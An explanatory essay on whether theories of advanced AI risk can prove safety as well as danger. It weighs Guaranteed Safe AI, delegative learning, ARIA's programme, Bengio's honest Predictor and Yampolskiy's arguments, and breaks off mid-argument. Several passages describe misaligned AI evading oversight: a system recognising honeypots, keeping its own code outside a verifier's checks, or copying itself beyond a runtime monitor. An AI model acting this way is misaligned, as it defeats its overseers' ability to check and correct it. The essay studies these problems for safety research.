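# Can a theory of advanced AI risk establish safety as well as danger?

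## What it would mean to show that advanced AI is dangerous, or that it is safe

Advanced AI means AI systems capable enough that their failure or misuse could cause a catastrophe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) reports that a number of prominent experts have argued that sufficiently advanced systems may threaten human survival or leave people permanently disempowered. Much of the argument is theoretical because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist. A theory of AI risk consists of stated assumptions and the reasoning from them to a conclusion about danger or safety. Most existing theories lead to the conclusion that advanced AI is dangerous. Could the same kind of reasoning show that serious risk is absent? And if an argument for danger turns out to be wrong, how much safer should we feel?

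Programmers know a small version of this problem. A single wrong answer shows that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none requires ruling out a wrong answer on every possible run. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) discussed a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which few they would want.

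From this Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...", a line programmers still repeat. It is too strong as a general statement. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them, if the set is small enough. Dijkstra himself applied the claim only to mechanisms treated as black boxes, where the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. Someone who uses the internal structure can reason about all the inputs at once, as Dijkstra went on to do for several short programs.

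So people can sometimes prove an absence, but only if there are few enough cases to check or they understand the structure well enough to cover the cases together. With advanced AI, both conditions are in doubt. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats the inputs and outputs of capable systems as effectively unbounded. As for structure, engineers can diagram a power grid as generators, lines and breakers and combine the failure rates of the parts, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, observe that modern neural networks do not divide into parts in that way.

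### Some systems, or all of them

"Advanced AI is dangerous" could mean that some advanced AI would be dangerous or that all of it would be. "Advanced AI is safe", where "safe" for now just means "not dangerous", is ambiguous in the same way. The two sentences therefore give four possible claims.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some advanced AI would be dangerous | One dangerous system | An argument that covers every system and finds it safe |
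| All advanced AI would be dangerous | An argument that covers every system and finds it dangerous | One safe system |
| Some advanced AI would be safe | One safe system | An argument that covers every system and finds it dangerous |
| All advanced AI would be safe | An argument that covers every system and finds it safe | One dangerous system |

One example is enough to prove that some advanced AI is dangerous, or that some is safe. Proving either claim about all advanced AI requires an argument that covers every system, including those nobody has designed yet. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the case for danger, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taken literally, the title is a claim about all superhuman AI, and a claim of that form is as hard to prove as the claim that all such AI will be safe.

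A claim about all systems can still sometimes be established without examining each one. Physicists reject every design for a perpetual motion machine without inspecting it, because the laws of thermodynamics rule them all out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes this comparison. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. In that reconstruction, controlling a superintelligence permanently would mean building a "perpetual safety machine", software that stays free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it modifies itself. The comparison is only as strong as the principle that takes the place of the laws of thermodynamics, and a record of buggy software is weaker support than a law of physics. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. It doesn't follow that every such system ends in catastrophe,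 since a system that nobody can certify might still run for centuries without harm.

The claims are also unequal in practice. For most people who worry about AI, one dangerous system could be enough to justify the worry, provided somebody builds and runs it. Reassuring them requires something much closer to "all advanced AI is safe". The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that safety would have to hold for every superintelligent system, ever, because once a careful group has built a safe one, other groups can reuse its ideas to build less safe systems. A flawless proof about one system would establish that some advanced AI is safe, but it would not address Nielsen's worry.

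### One system, many situations

Although the four claims pair off, danger seems much easier to show than safety because the two are asymmetric within each single system. A system is dangerous if one situation it could actually reach ends in catastrophe, and safe only if none does. Calling even one system safe is therefore a claim about all the situations it could reach.

The four claims differ in how many systems and situations they cover. "Some advanced AI would be dangerous" needs one system and one situation that ends in catastrophe, while "all advanced AI would be safe" needs every system to avoid catastrophe in every situation. With x for systems and s for situations, "some would be safe" has the form ∃x ∀s (there is a system such that, in every situation, no catastrophe follows), and "all would be dangerous" has the form ∀x ∃s (for every system there is a situation, perhaps a different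 one each time, that ends in catastrophe). Each of these last two claims is the negation of the other. In all four claims, only situations the system could reach count. If a system could do harm only with access to a weapons network, and nobody can give it that access, the situation does not count against it, so a safety claim has to name both a system and a use.

Catastrophes can come from misuse, where people turn a system to harmful ends, or from misalignment, where the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* traces misalignment to the difficulty of writing specifications that closely match what developers mean. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why the difference between misuse and misalignment matters for testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. (Both wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,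 which Yudkowsky co-founded.) To assess misuse, evaluators need to be better than attackers at finding harmful uses, but a misaligned system might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. Researchers sometimes set "honeypots", staged opportunities for a system to misbehave when it seems no one is watching. If the system misbehaves, they have found misalignment, but if it behaves well, it may either be aligned or have recognised the test.

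Success on a test proves that an AI system can do at least that much, but failure doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and prompts, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

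Still, showing that AI is dangerous is harder than showing that a program has a bug. A programmer can produce the bug, but nobody can produce a catastrophe as proof, and Navaie notes that researchers cannot ethically test to failure when the failure could be on the scale of a civilisation. They can instead describe a pathway, a particular course of events by which AI could lead to catastrophe. Nielsen sees two difficulties with this. The most convincing pathway would be detailed enough to check, and working it out would bring the danger closer. And any pathway that a person can describe in full does not require superhuman intelligence, so it cannot show what superhuman intelligence would add. He expects no bulletproof argument for or against existential risk. The danger side does have a logical advantage, since one example would be enough to prove its case, but that example is hard to get.

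### Lower and upper bounds

Few people in the dispute claim certainty. A danger claim may be that catastrophe is possible, likely, or nearly certain. A safety claim is that the chance of catastrophe is zero or below a stated bound. Civil aviation, for example, has a design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie cites this target only as an analogy, because AI lacks the accident statistics and the stable, well-defined failure modes that would make such a number meaningful.

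The asymmetry survives the move to probabilities. Suppose that analysts have worked out three pathways, A, B and C, with chances of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and let U stand for everything that nobody has listed. Then

P(A) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(U)

If the 2% estimate for pathway A is sound, it alone shows that the total risk is at least 2%, whatever the risk from the other pathways. An upper bound on the total requires a limit on every term. The listed pathways contribute at most 3.5% between them (less if they overlap), but we can't use that figure to limit the total without also limiting U, the risk from unlisted pathways.

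Lower bounds are not necessarily easy to establish. A pathway is a chain of steps, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step given the ones before. Ten steps at 80% each come to about 11%, so a vivid and detailed story can support a much lower probability than it seems to. The same applies to safety arguments that need many parts to hold. Dijkstra gives the chance that a program of N components is correct as roughly p^N, where p is the chance that each component is correct. With a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is about 37%.

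Nuclear engineers have long had to deal with U. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and adds up their probabilities. In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in such a model from uncertainty about the model itself, and both from "completeness uncertainty", the possibility that the model has left something out. For risks the model omits, the NRC turns to bounding analyses, which try to cap how much a risk could contribute without modelling it in detail. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. In their version, assessors trace pathways from a system's abilities to harm in society and estimate likelihoods in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. For wholly unforeseen risks, Wisakanto and colleagues can recommend little beyond adaptive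 strategies and an ample safety margin, and they grant that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

U is probably a worse problem for AI than for a reactor. A reactor does not discover new ways to fail, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect that an AI system may find failure paths absent from any diagram. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that the risk depends on the world around the model. For example, the model might use other models that developers release only later. If every pathway, listed or not, would need some ability, then showing that the system lacks it caps U as well, even without a complete list. But a test for that ability has to avoid the mistake of the 5%.

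### Three things that people call a null result

A report that a search for danger found none can mean any of three things, which differ greatly in value.

It may mean that a critic has refuted an argument for danger. The conclusion then loses that support but could still be true. If the critic shows that pathway A is impossible, the lower bound of 2% disappears, the listed total falls to 1.5%, and U does not change. If the critic shows only that the reasons for the 2% were poor, A is still possible and its probability is unknown.

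A "null result" may mean that a test for danger found none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the test was at finding danger. The term may also mean that someone has proved that the total risk lies below a stated bound. Only a proof of that kind establishes a safety claim, and "null result" is a poor name for it because the term suits refuted arguments and tests that found nothing.

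Refuted arguments and tests that find nothing are still evidence, and the standard way to weigh them is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose developers put the chance that a system is misaligned at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Their test has a 60% chance of revealing misalignment when it is present (its detection probability) and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the system is well aligned. If the test raises an alarm, the ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability of misalignment rises to 75%. If the test finds nothing, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the probability falls only to about 9.5%. It would barely fall at all if the detection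 probability were close to the false alarm rate.

The same arithmetic applies when an argument for danger is refuted. We compare how likely the argument was to fail if the danger were real with how likely it was to fail if there were no danger. People make plenty of bad arguments for true claims, so the ratio will often be close to 1.

How strong the evidence is and who has to supply it are separate questions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that it takes far less to raise a concern about a catastrophic risk than to set one aside. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likewise puts the burden of proof on developers, while granting that complete proof is unlikely in some domains. These are rules for acting under uncertainty, and they don't change the probability of catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes the blog Marginal Revolution as saying that long discussion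 breeds pessimism because destruction is so much easier to describe than how things hold together. That is a fair reason not to be impressed by the number of doom stories, but it doesn't refute a sound one. The fallacy in the title is the opposite error of treating uncertainty as if it were safety.

### Five positions

Koçak and colleagues used an ensemble of language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. A theory of AI risk has to assume both forecasts and causal claims.

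The literature contains five positions on what such theories can show. The first is that mathematics can establish safety. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must have some way to fail, and it proposes that people deploy only systems that come with a proof. (An earlier work, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), had allowed that proofs might give high confidence in a system's goals but no guarantee.) Second, Yampolskiy and others hold that people can prove danger but never safety, and some of them appeal to theorems about questions that no algorithm can settle. Third, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that theory already shows danger by default, so people should expect catastrophe unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Fourth, the essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues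 against them that theory without evidence shows neither danger nor safety, and points to the millions of people who use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. The fifth position is that developers can argue for safety only one system at a time, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use.

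## The view that mathematics can establish safety

Learning theory, the mathematics of how algorithms learn from data, includes theorems that give conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to do well and others that give conditions under which no learner can. People who think mathematics can establish safety hope for similar theorems about advanced AI. With a good enough theory, they could work out which systems are safe and which are not, and a finding of safety would deserve as much trust as a finding of danger.

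Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whose work MIRI has supported, is trying to build such a theory. In an interview with Will Petillo, she describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world, and uses them to make long-term plans. Through her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, she hopes to turn that description into a formal definition and work out what follows from it. She started to worry about AI when she saw that nothing in the mathematics makes a capable agent care about people. Her practical argument for theory is that an AI able to defend people against dangerous AI would have to plan far outside anything in its training data, and she thinks it extremely unclear whether today's algorithms would stay aligned there.

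### Regret and traps

The basic quantity in this kind of theory is regret, the reward that an agent misses because it did not know its environment at the start. Suppose the agent acts T times and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. Its regret in environment e is

Regret(T, e) = V*(T, e) − V(T, e)

where V* is the expected total reward of the best policy for someone who already knew e, and V is the expected total for the agent. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some function of T in every environment of a stated class. The bound is useful if that function grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per action then shrinks towards zero. A gambler choosing among a few slot machines, for example, can keep regret to the order of √T. Over 10,000 plays that is roughly 100 units of reward, or 1% per play. The gambler does it by trying every machine now and then, which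 is affordable because a bad pull costs only one pull.

Now suppose the agent must choose between two rooms whose doors lock behind it. In one possible world, the left room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the right room gives nothing. In another, the rewards are swapped, and the agent can't tell from outside which world it is in. If it goes left with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. For any p, the larger of these is at least T/2. The room that gives nothing is a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost reward.

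So no algorithm that learns only by trial can have a useful regret bound for a class of environments that contains this pair. Standard results avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that the environment resets after each episode. Those assumptions are reasonable for a slot machine, but a theory of catastrophe can hardly assume that every mistake is reversible.

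Kosoy addresses this problem with delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand some decisions to an adviser. She assumes that the adviser avoids traps and has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action. The agent delegates when it can't yet tell whether an action is safe, learns from what the adviser does, and acts alone once it knows enough. In the two-door example, one delegation can be enough. If the agent will meet 50 kinds of locked door over a million steps and can learn each from one demonstration, it needs 50 delegations. It can then act alone for the remaining steps, and its regret per step is again close to zero. Her proof covers only environments with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, so it shows that the approach can work in principle but not how to build a real system.

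Benjamin Plaut and colleagues study an agent whose payoff in each round is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, so it tries to maximise the product of the payoffs rather than their sum. They first show that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. To do better, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for an ordinary learner to learn when no catastrophe is possible, and that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. Their agent asks for help when its current situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As the number of rounds grows, both the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's shrink to zero. In later work they extend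 the result to environments where actions have lasting effects, including irreversible ones.

An agent can therefore learn safely in a world with traps if somebody already knows where the traps are. The guarantee is only as reliable as that person's knowledge. If an adviser has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each kind of door, the agent's chance of getting through 50 kinds is 0.99^50, or about 60%. It's reasonable to assume a reliable adviser for a warehouse robot, but it's hard to say who would advise a system that designs organisms nobody has seen before.

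Applying the theorem to a real adviser requires assuming that the adviser behaves like the one in the theorem. This is a bridging assumption, which connects a mathematical model to the real world, and the theorem contains no evidence for it. The negative result about the two doors also needs a bridging assumption, that the agent starts out ignorant. A system that has read much of what people have written already knows a lot about which doors to avoid. That knowledge may well keep it safe, but a guarantee would require showing that the knowledge is correct and that the system acts on it.

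### Guaranteed Safe AI

Another approach leaves the AI untrusted and checks what it proposes to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose lead writers were David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, describes a family of designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of what would happen in response to each possible output of the AI. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI or its output against both and produces a certificate that other people can inspect. In its most useful form the guarantee reads

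P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

for a stated number ε. The AI itself can stay a black box, which is a large advantage given how little anyone understands of the inside of a neural network. In exchange, the definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, with a margin of caution where possible.

In a small invented example, an AI schedules when to open the drain of a water tank that holds 100 units and now contains 60. In the world model, between 0 and 5 units flow in each hour, but the exact amount is unspecified. An open drain removes 5 units an hour, but in any given hour it fails with probability 0.001, independently of other hours. The specification requires the chance of an overflow in the next 24 hours to be at most one in a million.

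To store water, the AI proposes to keep the drain shut for six hours and open for the remaining 18. The verifier assumes the worst permitted inflow. After six hours the tank holds at most 90 units, and it then overflows only if the drain fails in at least three of the 18 hours. There are 816 ways to choose three hours out of 18, so the chance of that is at most 816 × 0.001³, or about 8 in 10 million, and the verifier accepts the plan. If the AI instead proposes seven hours, the tank may hold 95 units by the time the drain opens, and two failures are enough to make it overflow. The bound rises to about 1.4 in 10,000, and the verifier rejects the plan. Nobody needs to know how the AI produced either plan.

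However, the guarantee applies only to the model. Suppose real drains also fail in one hour out of a thousand, as the model assumes, but only because of power cuts that last three hours each. With the worst inflow, the approved plan then has about a 0.5% chance of overflow, more than 6,000 times the proven bound. The proof is still correct, but it relied on the bridging assumption that failures are independent, which was false.

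*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most δ at each step (the paper uses ε), a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^n. With hourly steps and δ = 0.001, this lower bound is about 97.6% for a day and about 0.02% for a year. With δ at one in a million, it is about 99% for a year. Uncertainty about the model can therefore easily outweigh the probability given in the proof, and long guarantees need extremely accurate models. Somebody also has to estimate δ, because the proof can't supply it.

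*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by pointing to the most worrying scenarios, which suppose an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such a system can predict the world well enough to take it over, the paper argues, then accurate world models are possible and people can have one too. This is only partly convincing. An AI trying to cause harm needs to predict the consequences of one plan that works, while a model for a safety proof has to cover every relevant consequence of whatever the AI may do. Predicting the results of one plan could be feasible long before building a model that complete.

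Specifications cause as much trouble as models. Engineers routinely write them for avoiding collisions or keeping a machine within safe limits. Writing one for "never give harmful advice" is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about what harm is. A rough substitute may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against the substitute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore also recommends narrow targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People can more or less write down what such a machine must never do.

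The verifier looks the most tractable of the three. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code that people can read. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, since the checker will reject the result if the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat. However, no checker can detect that a correct proof is about the wrong model.

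### How ARIA changed its plans

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has tried to turn these ideas into working tools in a programme called Safeguarded AI. In the first version of the programme's plan, or thesis, published in early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" like the one that approved the drain schedule.

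The second thesis, from May 2026, drops part of this. Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*. The first is that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected. ARIA had earmarked £18 million for fine-tuning machine-learning models, but therefore moved it to tools for formal modelling and proof. It cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, presumably because general-purpose models were improving quickly enough without it. The second reason is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

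Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where formal proof has its best record. Ammann cites an American military research programme that tested formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. So far, such proofs have taken much more work as systems grow, and she hopes AI can do most of it.

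This is a retreat from trying to prove advanced AI safe, although it may be a sensible one. A proof that a kernel is correct holds no matter who wrote the code, but if an AI wrote it, the proof doesn't show what else that AI might do. Verified infrastructure would close some pathways to catastrophe, such as a hacked power grid, which would reduce the total risk but not put an upper bound on it. ARIA's two reasons concern time and politics and don't count against the mathematics. But a method that arrives after the systems it was supposed to check, or that nobody has to use, wouldn't establish much about those systems.

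Ammann also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will have to focus on checking the specifications and the assumptions around them. The drain schedule, for example, failed because of the assumption about power cuts.

### The honest predictor

The adviser and the gatekeeper both monitor a system that might be dangerous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system in the first place if developers train an AI in the right way, only to predict and never to pursue goals.

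Their Predictor answers questions with probabilities. Developers train it on fixed data to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a prior. Most text enters the data as a record that someone said something, so the Predictor learns to explain why people express goals and is not supposed to adopt those goals. Developers never reward it for what happens after they release an answer, so training doesn't push it to favor one future over another. A guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to withhold any answer that would raise the risk too much.

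A trained Predictor never matches the posterior perfectly, and its errors could allow a disaster. Bengio and colleagues consider a harmful event H and call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set threshold. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which here measures distance from the posterior. Their central claim is that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss. A harm that takes many steps to bring about requires many underestimates of risk, all in the right places, and very few of the ways to be wrong by a given amount have that pattern.

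From this they derive the inequality

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, and an average over the bands can't exceed that. The inequality holds at every step of training, so it also covers Predictors that become dangerous on the way to becoming accurate.

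The bound depends on both R and C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If R stays the same but C is a billion, the bound is 1 and we learn nothing.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R could be by imagining the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

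The number is still misleading, for the same reason as with the drain. Errors in a neural network tend to have common causes. If a Predictor has learned to underrate slow psychological harm, that single flaw would cause most of the 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 1,000 in some band had such a flaw, R would be at least 0.001, and with C at 100 the bound would be no better than 10%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary a great deal with little effect on the loss. Finding out whether they do would require testing networks that nobody has trained yet.

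This is a counting argument for safety. It holds that few of the possible results of training are dangerous, so training is unlikely to produce one. (Others use the same form of argument for danger, saying that few possible minds share human values.) Counting is informative only if training selects possibilities roughly in the proportions in which they occur, and C measures how far training departs from those proportions. The case for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That's a good reason to expect C to be smaller than it would be for a system that developers reward for results, but it doesn't give C a value.

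Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They propose to sample Predictors at matched levels of loss and search them for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling is also hardest at low loss, where a finished Predictor would end up, because R refers to Predictors before training, and randomly initialised networks are almost never accurate.

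The argument is also limited in scope, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, agents that developers build on top of one, or dangers that the posterior fails to predict because there was too little data. They also have to assume that a perfect copy of the posterior would be safe enough behind the guardrail, because many releases that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. If all the premises hold, the argument bounds the risk from one pathway, misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. That would be a real achievement, though a much smaller one than bounding the overall chance of catastrophe.

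### Do the assumptions hold?

All of these results are conditional, and most critics accept the mathematics but doubt the conditions. For example, an engineer who has never heard of resonance, or seen a bridge shake itself apart, might assume that every load is steady and prove that her bridge will bear any load up to a certain size. Then a crowd crosses in step at the bridge's natural frequency, and the bridge collapses. Sceptics think proofs about complicated environments normally fail this way, because people can only prove something about such environments by making unrealistic assumptions.

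The defence is that she could have done better without knowing about resonance. Resonance occurs even in the simplest model of a vibrating object, a weight on a spring with a little friction. If the damping ratio, which measures the friction, is 1%, a force that varies smoothly at the natural frequency eventually moves the weight 50 times as far as a steady force of the same strength. No force up to that strength, whatever its rhythm, can move it more than about 64 times as far. An engineer who proves that her bridge can stand 64 times the steady deflection has therefore ruled out collapse from resonance, even if she has never heard of it. As with the inflow to the tank, she doesn't need to predict the force if she can prove something about all the forces that might occur.

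But she still has to assume a value for the damping, and it may be wrong. Defenders of theory can answer this too. They can calculate how much the result changes when an assumption fails, then use outside knowledge to check that the failure stays within the margin. In the spring model, the factor of 64 comes from a formula that is close to 2/(πζ) when the damping ratio ζ is small. If the true damping is half what she assumed, the factor doubles to about 127. A bridge built to stand 130 times the steady deflection is safe either way, so she only needs to measure the damping well enough to know that it is not below half a percent. This seems to me the mathematical camp's best reply. It replaces the demand for true assumptions, which nobody can meet, with a known limit on how wrong they can be.

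The reply works best when an assumption is only somewhat off, such as when a quantity in the model turns out larger or smaller than expected. It is much weaker when the model has left something out. In flutter, for instance, the wind pushes harder the more the bridge moves, so the force has no fixed limit, and the theorem about limited forces, though still true, no longer applies to the bridge.

Computer memory is a similar case. Programmers who prove software correct normally assume that memory keeps what the program has written to it. In an attack called rowhammer, a program reads the same row of memory cells repeatedly and very fast, until electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker can then change data that the software does not permit them to touch. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the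 physical properties of their hardware. It proposes extending the proofs to the hardware, using chips and sensors that have their own physics-based proofs and a guaranteed way of revealing tampering. This would deal with rowhammer, but the extended proofs would depend on new assumptions about a new lowest layer, and a capable adversary, human or artificial, would look for mistakes there.

Engineering theory has made bridges much safer. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers learned much of that theory from the collapses, and nobody wants to learn the theory of advanced AI from similar failures.

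*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses the objection that a proof covers only a simplified model. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics it quotes, gives the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that it would land safely on Mars. The paper grants that a model is never identical to the world, but argues that it only needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature.

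The water tank shows the benefit and the drawback of this approach. Suppose the verifier drops the assumption that failures are independent and keeps only the failure rate of one hour in a thousand. Over 18 hours the expected number of failures is 0.018, so the chance of three or more is at most 0.018/3, or 0.6%, however the failures cluster. This bound still holds when there are power cuts, but it is far above one in a million, so the verifier rejects the plan. It rejects every other plan too, because even leaving the drain open from the start gives a bound of about 0.27%. The operators would have to buy a better drain or gather evidence about how failures cluster. A cautious model of the whole economy, or of how people react to an AI, might likewise allow for so many possibilities that the verifier would reject every useful action.

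*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a second safeguard for models that turn out to be wrong. A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two diverge it hands control to a simpler, more conservative backup. This also helps answer the complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. In one such design, the verifier repeatedly checks that for the next couple of steps the backup could still bring the system back to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will stay safe for ever.

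This arrangement works very well for an aircraft or a chemical plant, but it requires that the error show up while recovery is still possible and that someone know which states are recoverable. These requirements raise the problem of traps again. If an AI has persuaded someone to do something irreversible, or has copied itself to a computer outside the monitor's reach, the monitor may not have shown an abnormal reading beforehand, and the backup may have no state to return to.

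Some bridging assumptions are much easier to check than others. For a drain or a DNA synthesiser, engineers can collect failure data and write down nearly everything that matters. For an adviser, they can at least examine its record in situations like those the agent will meet. For the honest Predictor, nobody yet knows how to measure the two numbers the argument depends on. The assumptions get harder to test as systems become more general, and fears about advanced AI mostly concern general systems.

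Impossibility theorems have the same weakness. Kosoy told Petillo that mathematicians can prove that one neural network cannot feasibly learn another in some situations. In practice, neural networks learn many real problems, apparently because the real world has some convenient property that nobody has managed to describe. Someone who had read only the theorem might have expected deep learning to fail. A proof that safety is impossible could also mislead people if it covers different systems and situations from the ones they will face.

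## The view that danger can be proved but safety cannot

Roman Yampolskiy, who likens permanent control of a superintelligence to perpetual motion, proposed in the early 2010s that developers formally verify AI systems. His later work convinced him that verification could only approach certainty. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he praised *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* but said that such methods might reach 99.9% and never 100%. He wanted a pause at that time, lasting until developers could explain, predict and control their systems, and permanent only if they never could. On another podcast, The Great Simplification, he said in 2026 that "a pause is not enough" and that people should never create general superintelligence.

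Part of his case is that checkers can be wrong too. Mathematicians have found mistakes in theorems accepted for centuries, and a program that checks other programs needs checking itself. He says that if aliens gave us a well-aligned superintelligence, we could use it to build our own. Without one, verifying each new system of equal or greater complexity would require a system already proven safe. But a proof checker can be short enough for people to read, and any remaining doubt about it doesn't grow as the systems it checks become more complex.

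Yampolskiy has a stronger argument about systems that change their own code. He agrees that engineers can verify small programs with fixed code, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. But a proof about a system's current code doesn't cover code it later writes for itself, and such a system could keep some of its code outside what the verifier checks. Developers could require a new proof before each change, but that only works if they control when changes happen.

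He also argues from the number of decisions a system makes. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years makes about 3 × 10^18. If each had an independent chance of one in 10^18 of ending in disaster, a disaster within the century would be about 96% likely. This is a good argument against relying on a measured failure rate, but doubt about a proof doesn't build up in the same way. A proof covers every decision at once, so a 0.1% chance that it contains a mistake means a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is worthless, whether the system has made one decision or 10^18. The doubt grows with time only if the world can drift away from the model that the proof uses.

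### From "no guarantee" to "almost certain"

Lex Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as putting the chance that AI eventually destroys civilisation at 99.99% or higher. The show notes to The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods* describe his figure of more than 99% as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast. To get from an impossibility claim to a forecast, he needs a premise about how the risk changes over time.

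If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the total risk is 63% over one century and 99% over five. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%, even though no single year is perfectly safe. Yampolskiy expects the yearly risk to rise, because more funding reliably makes systems more capable but doesn't make them safer at the same rate. He may be right, but this is a forecast about research, and none of the theorems below proves it.

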